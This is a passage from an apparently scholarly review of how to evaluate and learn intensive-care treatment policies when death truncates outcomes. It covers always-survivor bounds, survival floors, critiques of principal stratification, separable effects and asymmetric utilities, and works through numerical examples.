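Now suppose that 70% of the untreated survivors do well. Treatment might then lower the share of always-survivors who do well from 70% to 44% or raise it to 84%, so the data cannot determine which option is better for them, and adding more patients of the same kind would not change that.

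An analyst who assumed principal ignorability would get 60% and conclude that treatment harms always-survivors. The sensitivity check that Chu and colleagues used would not have changed that conclusion. It varies the ratio between the two groups' outcomes from 0.8 to 1.2, which here gives shares from 57% to 64%, all below 70%. The bounds allow ratios from 0 to about 2.3.

Some of that range is medically implausible. At the lower bound, every patient whom treatment saves from death does well, but fewer than half of the sturdier always-survivors do. An analyst who assumes that protected patients do no better than always-survivors could raise the lower bound to 0.60. The range would still include 0.70, so the question would remain open, but the likely error would now be to underrate the treatment.

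The width of the range, 0.40, is the number of protected patients divided by the number of always-survivors (20/50), as long as neither bound reaches 0 or 1. If treatment saves nobody, the range is a single point. The more lives a treatment saves, the less we can learn from the records about its effect on always-survivors. This is a problem in intensive care, where treatments are meant to save lives.

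Better records can help. Suppose the same 100 patients include 50 who are less ill and 50 who are severely ill, with these results.

| Record | Live if treated | Of these, doing well | Live if not treated | Always-survivors doing well if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 45 | 36 | 40 | 31 to 36 |
| Severely ill | 25 | 6 | 10 | 0 to 6 |

The severely ill half has 15 protected patients, but only 6 treated survivors there do well, so at least 9 of the protected patients do badly. The combined figures do not show this. Adding the two rows shows that between 31 and 42 of the 50 always-survivors do well if treated, which narrows the range from 0.44–0.84 to 0.62–0.84.

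A policy's value is uncertain only because of the patients it treats. In the undivided group, treating no one gives a value of exactly 0.70, and treating a random half gives one between 0.57 and 0.77.

Huang and Jiang estimate the bounds from a sample using doubly robust corrections like those described earlier. These corrections require smooth formulas, but the maximum and minimum in the bounds have corners. The estimator therefore uses the fitted models alone to decide which side of the corner each patient falls on, and applies the corrections to the rest of the formula. This is accurate as long as few patients lie very close to the corner.

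### Learning a policy when its value is a range

Because each policy's value is a range, an algorithm cannot simply pick the policy with the highest value. Huang and Jiang instead compare every policy with a benchmark, π₀, which the analyst chooses in advance. The regret of a policy π is V_AS(π₀) − V_AS(π), or how much worse off always-survivors would be under π than under the benchmark. The true regret is unknown, so the algorithm selects the policy that minimizes the largest regret the bounds allow, an approach called minimax regret. The new policy must also meet a survival floor, B(π) ≥ B(π₀), which means it must save at least as large a share of protected patients as the benchmark.

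The benchmark meets its own survival floor and has zero regret, so the best policy cannot be worse than the benchmark for always-survivors or save fewer protected patients. This guarantee is useful to a hospital considering a change in practice, provided the assumptions hold and the estimates are accurate.

Without the floor, the best policy treats patients when even the lower bound is better than no treatment and withholds treatment when even the upper bound is worse. In all other cases, it follows the benchmark.

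This rule may save too few protected patients to meet the floor. The algorithm then has to add treatment somewhere, and it starts where always-survivors lose least for each life saved. It measures that loss with two priority scores:

ρ_L(x) = p(x, 0){a_L(x) − m(x, 0)} / {p(x, 1) − p(x, 0)},

ρ_U(x) = p(x, 0){a_U(x) − m(x, 0)} / {p(x, 1) − p(x, 0)},

where a_L(x) and a_U(x) are the lower and upper bounds on a(x). Both scores give the change in the number of always-survivors doing well for each protected life that treatment saves, ρ_L in the worst case and ρ_U in the best. In the case above, 35 of the 50 always-survivors do well untreated and between 22 and 42 do well treated. Treatment costs 13 good outcomes at worst and adds 7 at best, and it saves 20 lives, so the scores are −0.65 and 0.35.

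The algorithm uses ρ_L to evaluate treating patients more often than the benchmark does, because the extra treatment could harm them. It uses ρ_U to evaluate treating them less often, because they could miss a benefit. It works down the scores until the policy meets the floor. If the last group is larger than necessary, the policy treats a random part of it.

### How the choice of benchmark decides the result

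Consider three equally large groups, shown here per 100 patients. The moderately ill are the patients from the case above.

| Group | Live if treated | Live if not | Always-survivors doing well if not treated | Always-survivors doing well if treated | ρ_L | ρ_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 95 | 90 | 81 | 71 to 76 | −2 | −1 |
| Moderately ill | 70 | 50 | 35 | 22 to 42 | −0.65 | 0.35 |
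| Severely ill | 40 | 30 | 15 | 20 to 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Treatment certainly harms always-survivors who are mildly ill and certainly helps those who are severely ill. The records don't show whether it helps or harms those who are moderately ill. Treating everyone would save 5, 20 and 10 lives in the three groups, or 35 in total. The best policy depends heavily on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Lives the floor requires | Mildly ill treated | Moderately ill treated | Severely ill treated | Lives saved |
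|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Treat a random 50% | 17.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 20 |
| Treat a random 80% | 28 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 28 |
| Treat everyone | 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 |

If the benchmark treats no one, it saves no protected patients, so every policy meets the floor. Then 25 of the 35 protected patients die to spare always-survivors a possible harm, which is the failure the floor was supposed to prevent.

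If the benchmark treats everyone, it saves all protected patients, and the new policy must do the same. It must treat every patient whose record indicates any chance that treatment would save a life, however bad treatment is for always-survivors. It can withhold treatment only for records where survival is equally likely with and without treatment. When treatment saves someone in every group, as it does here, only the benchmark meets the floor, so there is no new policy to learn.

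With the 80% benchmark, the floor is demanding but leaves some choice. Withdrawing treatment from the mildly ill brings the total down to 26 lives, two short of the floor. Always-survivors would lose at least one good outcome for each life gained by restoring that treatment, but at most 0.65 for each life gained by treating more of the moderately ill. The algorithm therefore raises the share of moderately ill patients treated from 80% to 90%.

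The survival floor sets a minimum number of survivors but doesn't specify who they are. The benchmark, which treats a random 80% of patients, would save 4 mildly ill, 16 moderately ill and 8 severely ill patients. The new policy saves 0, 18 and 10 in the same groups. Both save 28 patients, but the four mildly ill patients whom the benchmark would have saved die under the new policy.

The floor also determines how many good outcomes the policy gives up to save a life, although nobody has to state that number. Under the 80% benchmark, the policy gives up at most 0.65 good outcomes to save one more life. Under the 50% benchmark, the policy already saves more lives than the floor requires, so it does not give up any good outcomes to save another. The choice of benchmark sets these numbers, and the analyst learns them only at the end.

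Clinicians' current practice seems the most defensible benchmark, because the floor then requires a learned policy to save at least as many protected patients as doctors do. Huang and Jiang include this benchmark in their analysis of MIMIC-III patients, where the learned policy defaulted to it for most treatment decisions, as expected when the bounds are wide. They also show that when the bounds are narrow, the learned policy comes close to the best policy available to someone who knew the always-survivors' true outcomes.

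### How the bounds and the floor perform in simulations

Huang and Jiang tested the estimator on simulated samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 patients, with 500 runs for each setting. They evaluated policies that treated a random 30%, 50% or 70% of patients. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true bounds in 95.2% to 96.6% of runs, and the errors shrank as the samples grew.

They then learned policies with the same three shares as benchmarks. The best possible policy was guaranteed to raise the share of always-survivors doing well by at least 4.7, 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points respectively. The paper lists these numbers as positive regrets, but they must be gains, because a positive regret would mean that the best policy was worse than the benchmark, which is impossible. The gains are modest because they are the least that the new policy could achieve, and they fall as the floor rises.

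The floor restricted the choice of policy only when the benchmark treated more than 58% of patients. The learned policies saved more protected patients than the floor required below that level, but stayed close to the floor above it and sometimes fell slightly short. When the benchmark treated everyone, the learned policies appeared to beat the best policy that met the floor because they saved slightly fewer protected patients than the floor required. In theory, such shortfalls vanish in large samples, but a hospital with 1,000 patients would need a margin of safety.

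The simulation design favored the method in two ways. Logistic equations generated the treatments, survival and outcomes, so the logistic regressions that Huang and Jiang fitted were correctly specified, and they did better than the more flexible alternative. Protected patients' outcomes also came from the same equation as those of always-survivors, so principal ignorability held and the earlier method of Chu and colleagues could have recovered the exact value. A simulation in which protected patients fared worse than always-survivors would have been more useful because it would have shown how often the earlier method picks a harmful policy and how much benefit the cautious method gives up to avoid that.

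The method also has a narrower scope than the one being criticised. It handles a single yes-or-no treatment decision with a yes-or-no outcome. An analyst using the SOFA score has to reduce it to a question such as whether the score got worse, so a rise of one point counts the same as a rise of ten. Huang and Jiang expect bounds for continuous outcomes to resemble Lee bounds, which economists use when a programme affects who has a wage to measure. In the example of 1,000 patients, 500 of the 700 ventilated survivors are always-survivors, so the bounds would be the mean function of the worst 500 and of the best 500 among those 700.

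### Floors, sorting and penalties

Chu and colleagues had already suggested a survival floor in 2023 but did not test it. The analyst would maximise the estimated always-survivor value among policies that keep the chance of surviving past a chosen time t at or above a chosen level Δ. This floor needs no benchmark, and t can be much later than when clinicians measure the outcome. Huang and Jiang count survival only up to that measurement, so if it is taken at 48 hours, a policy that postpones deaths from the second day to the fourth would pass their floor.

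But choosing Δ is difficult, because the number of points lost per life saved can rise suddenly. In the 1,000-patient example, ventilating the severely ill saves 160 lives, but 100 always-survivors lose 10 points each, or 6.25 points per life saved. Ventilating the less ill saves 40 lives, but 400 always-survivors lose 10 points each, or 100 points per life saved. A hospital can reach a survival rate of 66% by ventilating only the severely ill. If it sets Δ at 68%, always-survivors lose 16 times as many points for each additional life saved.

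Chu and colleagues also suggested sorting patients by their predicted stratum. Patients likely to survive both with and without treatment count as always-survivors, and the learned policy decides their treatment. Patients unlikely to survive either way count as never-survivors and receive whatever gives them the best chance of living. Everyone else counts as protected and receives treatment. The analyst chooses the cutoffs for "likely" and "unlikely".

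This can work well. In the example, the less ill have an 88% chance of surviving with ventilation and an 80% chance without it, while the severely ill have a 52% chance with it and a 20% chance without it. With cutoffs of 75% and 10%, the less ill count as always-survivors and go without ventilation, while the severely ill count as protected and receive it. Under that policy, 80% of the protected patients survive and the average always-survivor loses only 2 points. But if the upper cutoff is 85%, the less ill also count as protected, and the hospital ventilates everyone. The upper cutoff determines whether 40 people live and whether 400 others lose function, and the method doesn't specify where to set it.

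Sorting can also misclassify whole groups. Patients with a 50% chance of survival with or without treatment fall between the cutoffs and count as protected, although treatment does not change their chance of survival. Protection depends on the gap between the two chances, which is why Huang and Jiang's scores divide by it.

With the 95% cutoff that Park and colleagues suggest, no one in the example would qualify for the learned policy.

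Their other proposal is a penalty for deaths, which they write as the policy that maximises

V̂_AS(π) + λ{1 − S*(π)},

where V̂_AS(π) is the estimated value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The preprint by Park and colleagues defines S*(π) as the probability of surviving past time t. This makes 1 − S*(π) the death rate, so a positive λ rewards deaths, although the text around the formula describes a penalty. In the conference slides, Park and colleagues define S*(π) as the death rate. The added term is then λ times the survival rate, which is clearly what they intended.

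The difference matters to anyone who programs the formula as printed. Here are the four policies from the example with λ set at 100.

| Policy | Always-survivor value | Survival rate | Total with S* as the death rate | Total with S* as the survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate no one | 70 | 50% | 120 | 120 |
| Ventilate only the severely ill | 68 | 66% | 134 | 102 |
| Ventilate only the less ill | 62 | 54% | 116 | 108 |
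| Ventilate everyone | 60 | 70% | 130 | 90 |

Ventilating only the severely ill is the best policy under the slides' definition for any λ between 12.5 and 200. Under the preprint's definition, ventilating no one is best, and raising λ only increases its lead over the policies that save more lives.

Raising either the penalty or the floor makes the algorithm give up more of the always-survivors' function to save lives. A penalty is a weight on death that the analyst chooses directly, and the survival rate she chooses as a floor implies such a weight. Someone who turned to always-survivors to avoid putting a number on death therefore needs one again once the policy has to protect other patients too.

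Floors and penalties still differ from scoring death in the reward, because they count each life saved equally, whatever the patient's later condition. When the reward scores death, saving a patient who then lives with a function of 30 adds less than saving one who lives with a function of 90. Counting lives equally avoids judging whose life is worth more, but it also ignores the preferences of patients who would rather die than survive in a certain condition.

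### Effects on function and survival side by side

Clinical trial reports can avoid the trade-off by separately presenting the effect among always-survivors and the difference in restricted mean survival time, as Ortholand and colleagues prefer.

Their simulations are a strong argument for doing so. They simulated 15-month trials with visits every three months and generated 100 datasets for each scenario. In two scenarios, treatment slowed the loss of function among always-survivors by one point a month, but it lengthened patients' lives in the beneficial scenario and shortened them in the mixed one.

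| Month | Effect among always-survivors, both scenarios | Months of life gained, beneficial scenario | Months of life gained, mixed scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.16 | −2.16 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.42 | −3.42 |

The effect among always-survivors is identical in the two scenarios at every visit. A doctor who saw only that effect could not tell a drug that gives patients an average of 3.4 more months from one that takes 3.4 months away. (The published settings for the two scenarios are also identical, apparently a misprint, because the results are mirror images.)

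The two effects are hard to estimate. Ortholand and colleagues describe their estimators' performance as good, but at nine months in the mixed scenario only 16% of the 95% intervals contained the true loss of survival time. The estimates exaggerated the loss but had the right direction, so a reader would still have seen that there was a loss. The estimated effect among always-survivors becomes least reliable when deaths are most common. By month 15, when about four-fifths of the patients had died, it ranged from roughly −6 to 21 points, while the true effect was 15.

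Ortholand and colleagues also re-analysed a trial of the drug olesoxime in 512 ALS patients. The original analysis found no effect on survival but better scores at nine months on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities. That benefit was gone by 18 months, and the comparison included only patients who were still alive. About 24% of patients had died by the end of the trial.

In the new analysis, the 95% interval for the effect among always-survivors was −0.04 to 1.78 points at 12 months and −1.09 to 1.71 points at 18 months. The intervals for survival time ran from a loss of 0.24 months to a gain of 0.31 at 12 months, and from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.78 at 18 months. The drug may have helped a little, but the trial cannot establish that it did.

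These intervals also leave out some uncertainty. To estimate who the always-survivors were, Ortholand and colleagues assumed that a patient's survival on the drug was unrelated to their survival on placebo after accounting for age, sex, initial function and the course of the disease so far. They mention that their data lacked genetic factors. If such factors affect both survival and function, the true effect could lie outside the interval. Unlike the bounds of Huang and Jiang, these intervals do not account for that possibility.

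The estimands that rank death last gave clearer results. At 12 months, the estimated share of patients who would do better on the drug was between 53% and 60%, above the break-even 50%. Ortholand and colleagues observe that these estimands tend to show larger effects when a treatment improves both survival and function. A reader who considers death worse than any loss of function would see some evidence for olesoxime at 12 months, but a reader who looks at the two effects separately would not.

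## The view that always-survivors are the wrong target

Huang and Jiang's survival floor protects the lives of other patients, but only always-survivors' function counts. Many statisticians object that nobody can tell who the always-survivors are, that no experiment could confirm what researchers assume about them, and that doctors have to treat everyone, including the patients whose lives depend on the decision.

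Much of the debate took place in *The International Journal of Biostatistics* in 2011 and 2012. It began when Judea Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification: a Goal or a Tool?*, asked researchers to explain what they use principal strata for. Pearl, a computer scientist, accepted that a stratum such as the always-survivors may be the real subject of a study when some patients die before measurement. He objected to researchers who study strata because the framework requires it, whether or not this answers their question. One of his examples was the effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education, apart from its effect through the father's education. Pearl complained that principal strata define this effect only in families where the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education. A hospital could make a similar complaint if it asked how to treat 1,000 patients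 and got an answer that applied to only 500 of them.

Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, was more critical of targeting always-survivors in particular. He concluded that the effect among them has little practical value by itself for estimating the effects of an intervention.

### Nobody can point to an always-survivor

Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, think researchers simply assume that principal strata exist. In their view, a stratum is real only if something measurable about the patient before treatment determines how that patient would respond to each option.

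Dawid and Didelez argue that if behaviour involves chance, it makes no sense to ask which stratum a person belongs to. Their example is people who may or may not take a medicine. An economist might assume that people have fixed preferences, so anyone who knew those preferences could predict who would take it. A psychologist might reply that people often don't do what they said they would. Dawid and Didelez extend the objection to death. They also consider a focus on always-survivors typically unhelpful, because doctors cannot identify always-survivors when choosing a treatment.

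Of the two objections, the one about identifying patients is weaker. Researchers can calculate a policy's value without identifying the always-survivors, because they weight each patient by the estimated chance that the patient is one. Doctors can also follow the policy without knowing a patient's stratum, because it uses only the patient's record.

The chances of being an always-survivor can also be informative. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, consider the effect among always-survivors a suitable target and examine what membership depends on. In their example, some people would be always-survivors if they were under 60, but at 60 or over they would survive only with treatment or not at all. Recorded age therefore gives some information about who the always-survivors are.

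But membership can also depend on things that differ between hospitals. A patient who would survive with or without a ventilator in a well-staffed unit might need one to survive in a unit with too few nurses. The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar point about vaccine trials at the University of Pennsylvania's 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials. He said that researchers don't know who belongs to a stratum in the trial, or who would belong to it in the next population. The always-survivors described by a value estimated in Boston may therefore differ from those at another hospital, even if the two hospitals admit similar patients.

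The objection about chance is harder to answer. Suppose a patient's survival depends partly on whether a blood clot forms on Thursday, and nothing about her on Monday determines whether it will. Then on Monday there may be no fact about whether she is an always-survivor. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that lets researchers reason about what would have happened without assuming that everything has a fixed cause. When the outcome is pure chance, as in Russian roulette, it treats the results under the two options as independent.

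This would preserve the strata but undermine the monotonicity assumption. For example, 100 patients might each have an 80% chance of living with treatment and a 60% chance without it.

| Stratum | If the two outcomes are independent | If treatment never kills |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 48 | 60 |
| Protected patients | 32 | 20 |
| Harmed patients | 12 | 0 |
| Never-survivors | 8 | 20 |

The treatment improves every patient's chance of survival, yet 12 patients in the first column die when treated but would have lived untreated. If survival is random in this way, monotonicity holds only for patients who are certain to live with treatment or certain to die without it, which describes few intensive care patients.

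### No experiment could confirm the strata

Robins was sceptical of the effect he had proposed. *Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) objects that estimating it generally requires assumptions that no real experiment could prove wrong.

A trial can estimate an ordinary average effect by measuring each treatment's average outcome in a separate group. But the share of always-survivors depends on how each patient would fare under both treatments. If 80% of patients live with treatment and 60% without it, always-survivors could make up anywhere from 40% to 60% of the population, and even a trial with a million patients would not narrow that range. Giving each patient both treatments in turn would not help, because a patient who dies on the first cannot try the second.

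Zehavi and Nevo call monotonicity and principal ignorability "cross-world" assumptions, because each links what happens under one treatment to what would have happened under the other. A trial can sometimes refute monotonicity but can't confirm it, and it can't test principal ignorability at all.

Defenders have shown that experiments can provide some information about the strata. Zaidi, Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2019), in *Quantifying and Detecting Individual Level 'Always Survivor' Causal Effects*, found that randomisation alone can reveal effects on individual always-survivors. Suppose, for example, that 90% of treated patients in a randomised trial live and do well, while 30% of untreated patients live but do badly. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of patients would live either way and do better with treatment.

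This requires low mortality and a large effect. In the earlier example of moderately ill patients, 42 of every 100 live and do well with treatment, and 15 of every 100 live but do badly without it. These add up to only 57, so the two groups need not overlap. The reply refutes the claim that nobody could ever detect an effect in the stratum, but it gives little practical help in intensive care.

### The parallel with compliers

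Many researchers accept a similar stratum, the compliers, in trials where some participants do not follow their assigned treatment. Compliers would take a drug if assigned to it and would not take it otherwise. Nobody can observe both reactions in the same person, yet economists and statisticians have written extensively about the drug's effect among compliers. Defenders can argue that if this effect is acceptable, so is an effect among always-survivors.

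Tchetgen Tchetgen considers compliers less problematic in some trials. If the control group has no access to the drug, anyone who takes it in the treatment group is a complier, so researchers can identify the compliers in that group. Similarly, under monotonicity, every untreated survivor is an always-survivor. But the lack of access guarantees the corresponding assumption in the drug trial, whereas nothing in an intensive care unit guarantees that ventilation never kills a patient who would otherwise live.

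The two strata also leave out very different people. The complier stratum leaves out people who would never take the drug. The drug cannot help or harm them, so omitting them hides none of its effects. The always-survivor stratum leaves out protected patients, whose survival depends on the treatment decision. Dawid and Didelez add that compliers can be of direct interest because doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but cannot force them. Defenders can therefore use the comparison with compliers to answer the complaint that strata are unobservable, but not to justify ignoring protected patients.

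### Doctors must treat everyone

*Causal Inference for All* warns that a recommendation based on always-survivors may expose other patients to an ineffective or harmful treatment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the effect among always-survivors may have no clear role in decisions when that group is small or empty, which becomes more likely as treatment decisions accumulate.

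In the severely ill half of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 52% live with ventilation, and the survivors have a mean function of 20. Without ventilation, 20% live, with a mean function of 30. A family can use these four numbers to decide what they would want. If doctors tell them only that ventilation lowers always-survivors' mean function by 10 points, they can't know that it also more than doubles the chance of living.

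None of the four numbers involves a principal stratum. Dawid and Didelez prefer this kind of decision-theoretic approach, which compares what is likely to happen under each option and leaves out what would have happened under the option not taken. The family still has to weigh death against poor function, as does anyone who scores death in the reward, but they don't need to know how the same person's outcomes under the two options are related.

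Rubin could reply that the four numbers do not show whether ventilation damages anyone's organs. Survivors' function might fall from 30 to 20 because the ventilator injures lungs, or because it keeps frailer patients alive. The effect among always-survivors separates these explanations, which matters to anyone trying to build a gentler ventilator. This reply supports using the effect to answer a scientific question, but which policy a hospital should choose depends on everyone the policy treats.

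The disagreement matters less when treatment hardly affects who survives. If it affects nobody's survival, all survivors are always-survivors, and their average function is a sensible score. At the Pennsylvania conference, the statistician Devan Mehrotra defended principal strata by citing a trial of an HIV vaccine that his team considered less likely to prevent infection. The trial measured the vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would become infected whether or not they received the vaccine. If the vaccine prevented few infections, nearly everyone who caught HIV in either group belonged to that stratum. In the 1,000-patient example, by contrast, 200 of the 700 patients doctors could keep alive are outside the target.

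Other defenders claim only a limited use for particular strata. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, concede that one such measure, used to judge whether an immune response can stand in for a vaccine's effect, is not of ultimate scientific interest. They still find it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early trials. The always-survivor value could have a similar supporting role, as a warning that a policy harms patients who were never in danger of dying from the decision. A survival floor would still be needed to guard against policies that lower survival.

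### What trial guidelines allow

Defenders can also point to official guidance. In its 2019 addendum ICH E9(R1), the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug trials, asks researchers to state their estimands. It lists five strategies for handling events such as death or a change of treatment, and one of them is to use a principal stratum. Kahan and colleagues explain that the simplest strategy, which uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred, cannot work for death.

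They give the example of FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to give fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Surgeons sometimes cancel an operation after the trial has assigned the patient to a group, so the researchers chose to study patients who would have surgery under either assignment. This stratum is fairly harmless because the fluids can't affect a patient whose surgery never takes place. To account for death, the trial used a composite outcome, days alive and out of hospital within 90 days.

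By January 2024, regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places required drug applications to state their estimands. That gives principal strata a recognised place in trials, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. According to *Causal Inference for All*, few researchers have adopted the effect among always-survivors, partly because it describes an unobserved and often healthier group. The guideline also concerns how to report a treatment's effect. A company that reports the effect among always-survivors can also report deaths, but an algorithm that maximises the always-survivor value won't account for deaths unless someone adds them to its objective.

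### Splitting a treatment in two

Stensrud and colleagues would replace the effect among always-survivors with conditional separable effects. The researcher first describes two parts of the treatment, one that acts on survival and another that acts on function without affecting survival. The effect of the second part is then

E[Y(1, d) − Y(0, d) | alive under d],

where the first number in brackets says whether the patient receives the part that acts on function, and d says whether the patient receives the part that acts on survival. Because the first part has no effect on survival, the same people live whether or not they receive it. Their outcomes can be compared without asking who would have lived under another treatment.

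Their example is a chemotherapy drug that slows a cancer but also causes nausea by acting on receptors in the brain. Chemists might alter the drug so that it still slows the cancer but no longer reaches those receptors. The separable effect compares quality of life on the two versions among patients who survive on either.

Sedation is a possible case in intensive care, since patients on ventilators often receive sedatives and doctors can vary the dose. Lecture slides titled *Principal Stratification* (2018) describe a trial that randomly assigned 336 ventilated patients to interruptions of their sedatives or to standard care. Suppose breathing support is the part that affects survival and deep sedation is the part that affects function. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose also that deep sedation lowers every survivor's later function by 8 points and doesn't change who lives.

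| Care for all 1,000 patients | Patients who live | Mean function of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing support with deep sedation | 700 | 51.4 |
| Breathing support with light sedation | 700 | 59.4 |
| Neither | 500 | 70 |

The separable effect of deep sedation is 51.4 − 59.4, or −8 points, among all 700 patients who live with breathing support, including the 200 protected patients. This effect is useful to know because the hospital can lighten the sedation and keep the ventilators. The effect of usual ventilation among always-survivors is −10 points. The other 2 points come from breathing support itself, which might, for example, injure the lungs.

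A trial could compare the first two rows. If more patients died under deep sedation, the split would be wrong, because sedation would affect survival. Equal numbers of deaths would support the split but not prove it, since sedation might kill ten patients and save ten others. Stensrud and colleagues therefore use an assumption that a trial can refute but not fully confirm, in place of assumptions that no trial could test.

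The sedation split is only partly credible. Doctors can give less sedative, but deep sedation may keep patients on the ventilator longer, and some may die of infections they catch while on it. Stensrud and colleagues note that a split can still work if such effects on survival appear only after the study ends. The sedation split is therefore more credible for function at 48 hours than at three months. It also works only for patients on breathing support, because deep sedation without a ventilator can stop a patient's breathing and so affect survival.

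Many other intensive care treatments are harder to split. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, which helps the kidneys work and the patient survive, and nobody can give the drug's effect on the kidneys without its effect on survival. Stensrud and colleagues think that when researchers can't describe a plausible split, it is unclear what any effect on function apart from survival means, including the effect among always-survivors.

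For a single decision, the two camps can arrive at the same formula. If the first record contains everything that affects both survival and function, the separable effect of a treatment among patients who would live without its survival part equals the difference between Chu and colleagues' averages for treating everyone and treating no one. Zehavi and Nevo use the same matching method to estimate both effects. The separable interpretation requires a meaningful split of the treatment, but not monotonicity. In the sedation example, the average for treating everyone would describe patients who receive deep sedation without breathing support, which no doctor should try.

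Separable effects offer a good way to score policies that control only the part of treatment that affects function. If an algorithm chose the depth of sedation for patients already on ventilators, and sedation had no effect on survival, the same patients would live under every policy, so a plain average of their function would be a fair score. But this method does not help with deciding whom to ventilate, because that choice changes who survives.

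### Comparing patients while both are alive

Another alternative is to compare patients before either dies. Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *Robust Evaluation of Treatment Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Truncation by Death*, pair a random treated patient with a random untreated one and compare them at the last visit when both are alive. If the treated patient has readings up to day five and the untreated one only up to day two, the comparison uses day two for both. In symbols, the average difference is

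E[Y¹(M) − Y⁰(M)], where M = min(T¹, T⁰, t).

Y¹ and T¹ are the treated patient's outcome and last visit, Y⁰ and T⁰ are the untreated patient's, and t is the latest visit the researcher wants to use. Because the two patients are different people, a randomised trial can estimate the result without any assumption about strata. The researchers prefer a version that pairs patients with the same baseline record.

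The matched comparison can give a nonzero result even when treatment does not affect the outcome, if an unrecorded trait influences both how long patients live and how fast they get better or worse. In one such simulation, with 250 patients per trial, the matched comparison averaged 0.14 when the true effect was zero. Hayden and colleagues' estimator for always-survivors averaged 0.45 and varied more than twice as much from run to run. The matched comparison therefore seems more robust to this problem.

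Its size is harder to interpret because pairs that include an early death are compared at an earlier visit. Suppose a treatment improves function by one point a day, and researchers want the effect at day five. If a third of the pairs include a patient whose last reading is on day two, the average difference is 4 points instead of 5. Baklicharov and colleagues describe a correction, but it needs further assumptions about how the effect develops over time.

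The method has been applied to DEVOTE, a trial of two insulins in people with type 2 diabetes. Among 6,527 patients, those on insulin degludec had 0.043 fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar per person by week 132 than those on insulin glargine (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.069). Only 363 patients died, so death cut short few comparisons, but it would cut short many more in intensive care. The method also doesn't count saving a life as a benefit, so a treatment that saved hundreds of patients but slightly lowered function while they were ill would look harmful.

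*Causal Inference for All* compares outcomes over the time a patient would be alive under both treatments, and separately measures outcomes over the time that one treatment adds. If a protected patient would die on day two without ventilation and on day ten with it, the second measure describes her function over the eight added days, so doctors can see whether the extra time is worth having. These measures include every patient, but they depend on two possible dates of death for each patient, and nobody can observe both. The paper therefore also proposes separable effects for the whole population, which avoid this problem but again require a credible split.

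### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Principal strata can also serve a policy that counts everybody. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the view that a doctor who kills a patient with a treatment does something worse than one who fails to save a patient by withholding it. Treating a protected patient earns u_g points, and treating a harmed patient costs u_l points. Every treatment also has a cost c. The expected gain from treating patients with record x is

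u_g τ(x) + (u_g − u_l)h(x) − c,

where τ(x) is the treatment's average effect on survival and h(x) the share of patients it harms. If the two kinds of death count equally, the middle term disappears, and the policy needs only ordinary survival rates. Otherwise it depends on h(x), which no trial can measure.

The score can depend heavily on this share, as with the 100 patients who have an 80% chance of living with treatment and a 60% chance without it. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each patient that treatment saves and loses 3 for each it kills, with no other penalty for treating. If treatment kills nobody, treating all 100 earns 20 points. If survival under the two options is independent, treatment saves 32 patients and kills 12, for a total of −4. The policy would then withhold treatment, and 20 more patients would die than if it had treated them all.

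Since the harmed share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, the total could range from 20 to −20. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative. Their method withholds treatment if the alternative is treating no one, because treating might lose 20 points, but it treats if the alternative is treating everyone, because withholding might lose just as much. When they applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive test of the heart and lungs, the recommended policies also varied substantially with the alternative and the weights.

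In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that such weights can lead to absurd advice. A player forced to play with one bullet in a six-chamber gun can switch to a seven-chamber gun with one bullet, which lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that only the six-chamber gun would kill the player, so switching saves a life, and a 5/42 chance that only the seven-chamber gun would, so switching causes a death. Under a rule that counts a death caused by switching twice as much as a life saved, the player should keep the six-chamber gun.

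*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the same preference can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose 86% of defendants avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% do so if a judge releases them without it. A judge might still choose release. That may be reasonable, but a judge has reasons to avoid imposing bail that have no counterpart in the roulette game, where only survival is at stake.

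Medicine may not support the asymmetry either. Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, notes that "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and cites the physician Louis Lasagna's warning that anyone who followed the maxim literally would deny important treatment to everyone. Mikhaeil wants statisticians to estimate benefits and risks, and patients to weigh them with their doctors. A patient who particularly fears dying from a treatment could still refuse it, and the hospital would not impose that preference on everyone else.

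Gelman and Mikhaeil also propose a way to keep the asymmetric weights. They compare each person's chances under the two options before applying the weights, so there is no need to imagine a fixed result for each option. In the roulette game, switching raises every player's chance of living, so it harms no one. Treatment likewise raises each of the 100 patients' chance of living from 60% to 80%, so the rule would now treat them all.

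## Whether the identifying assumptions hold in intensive care

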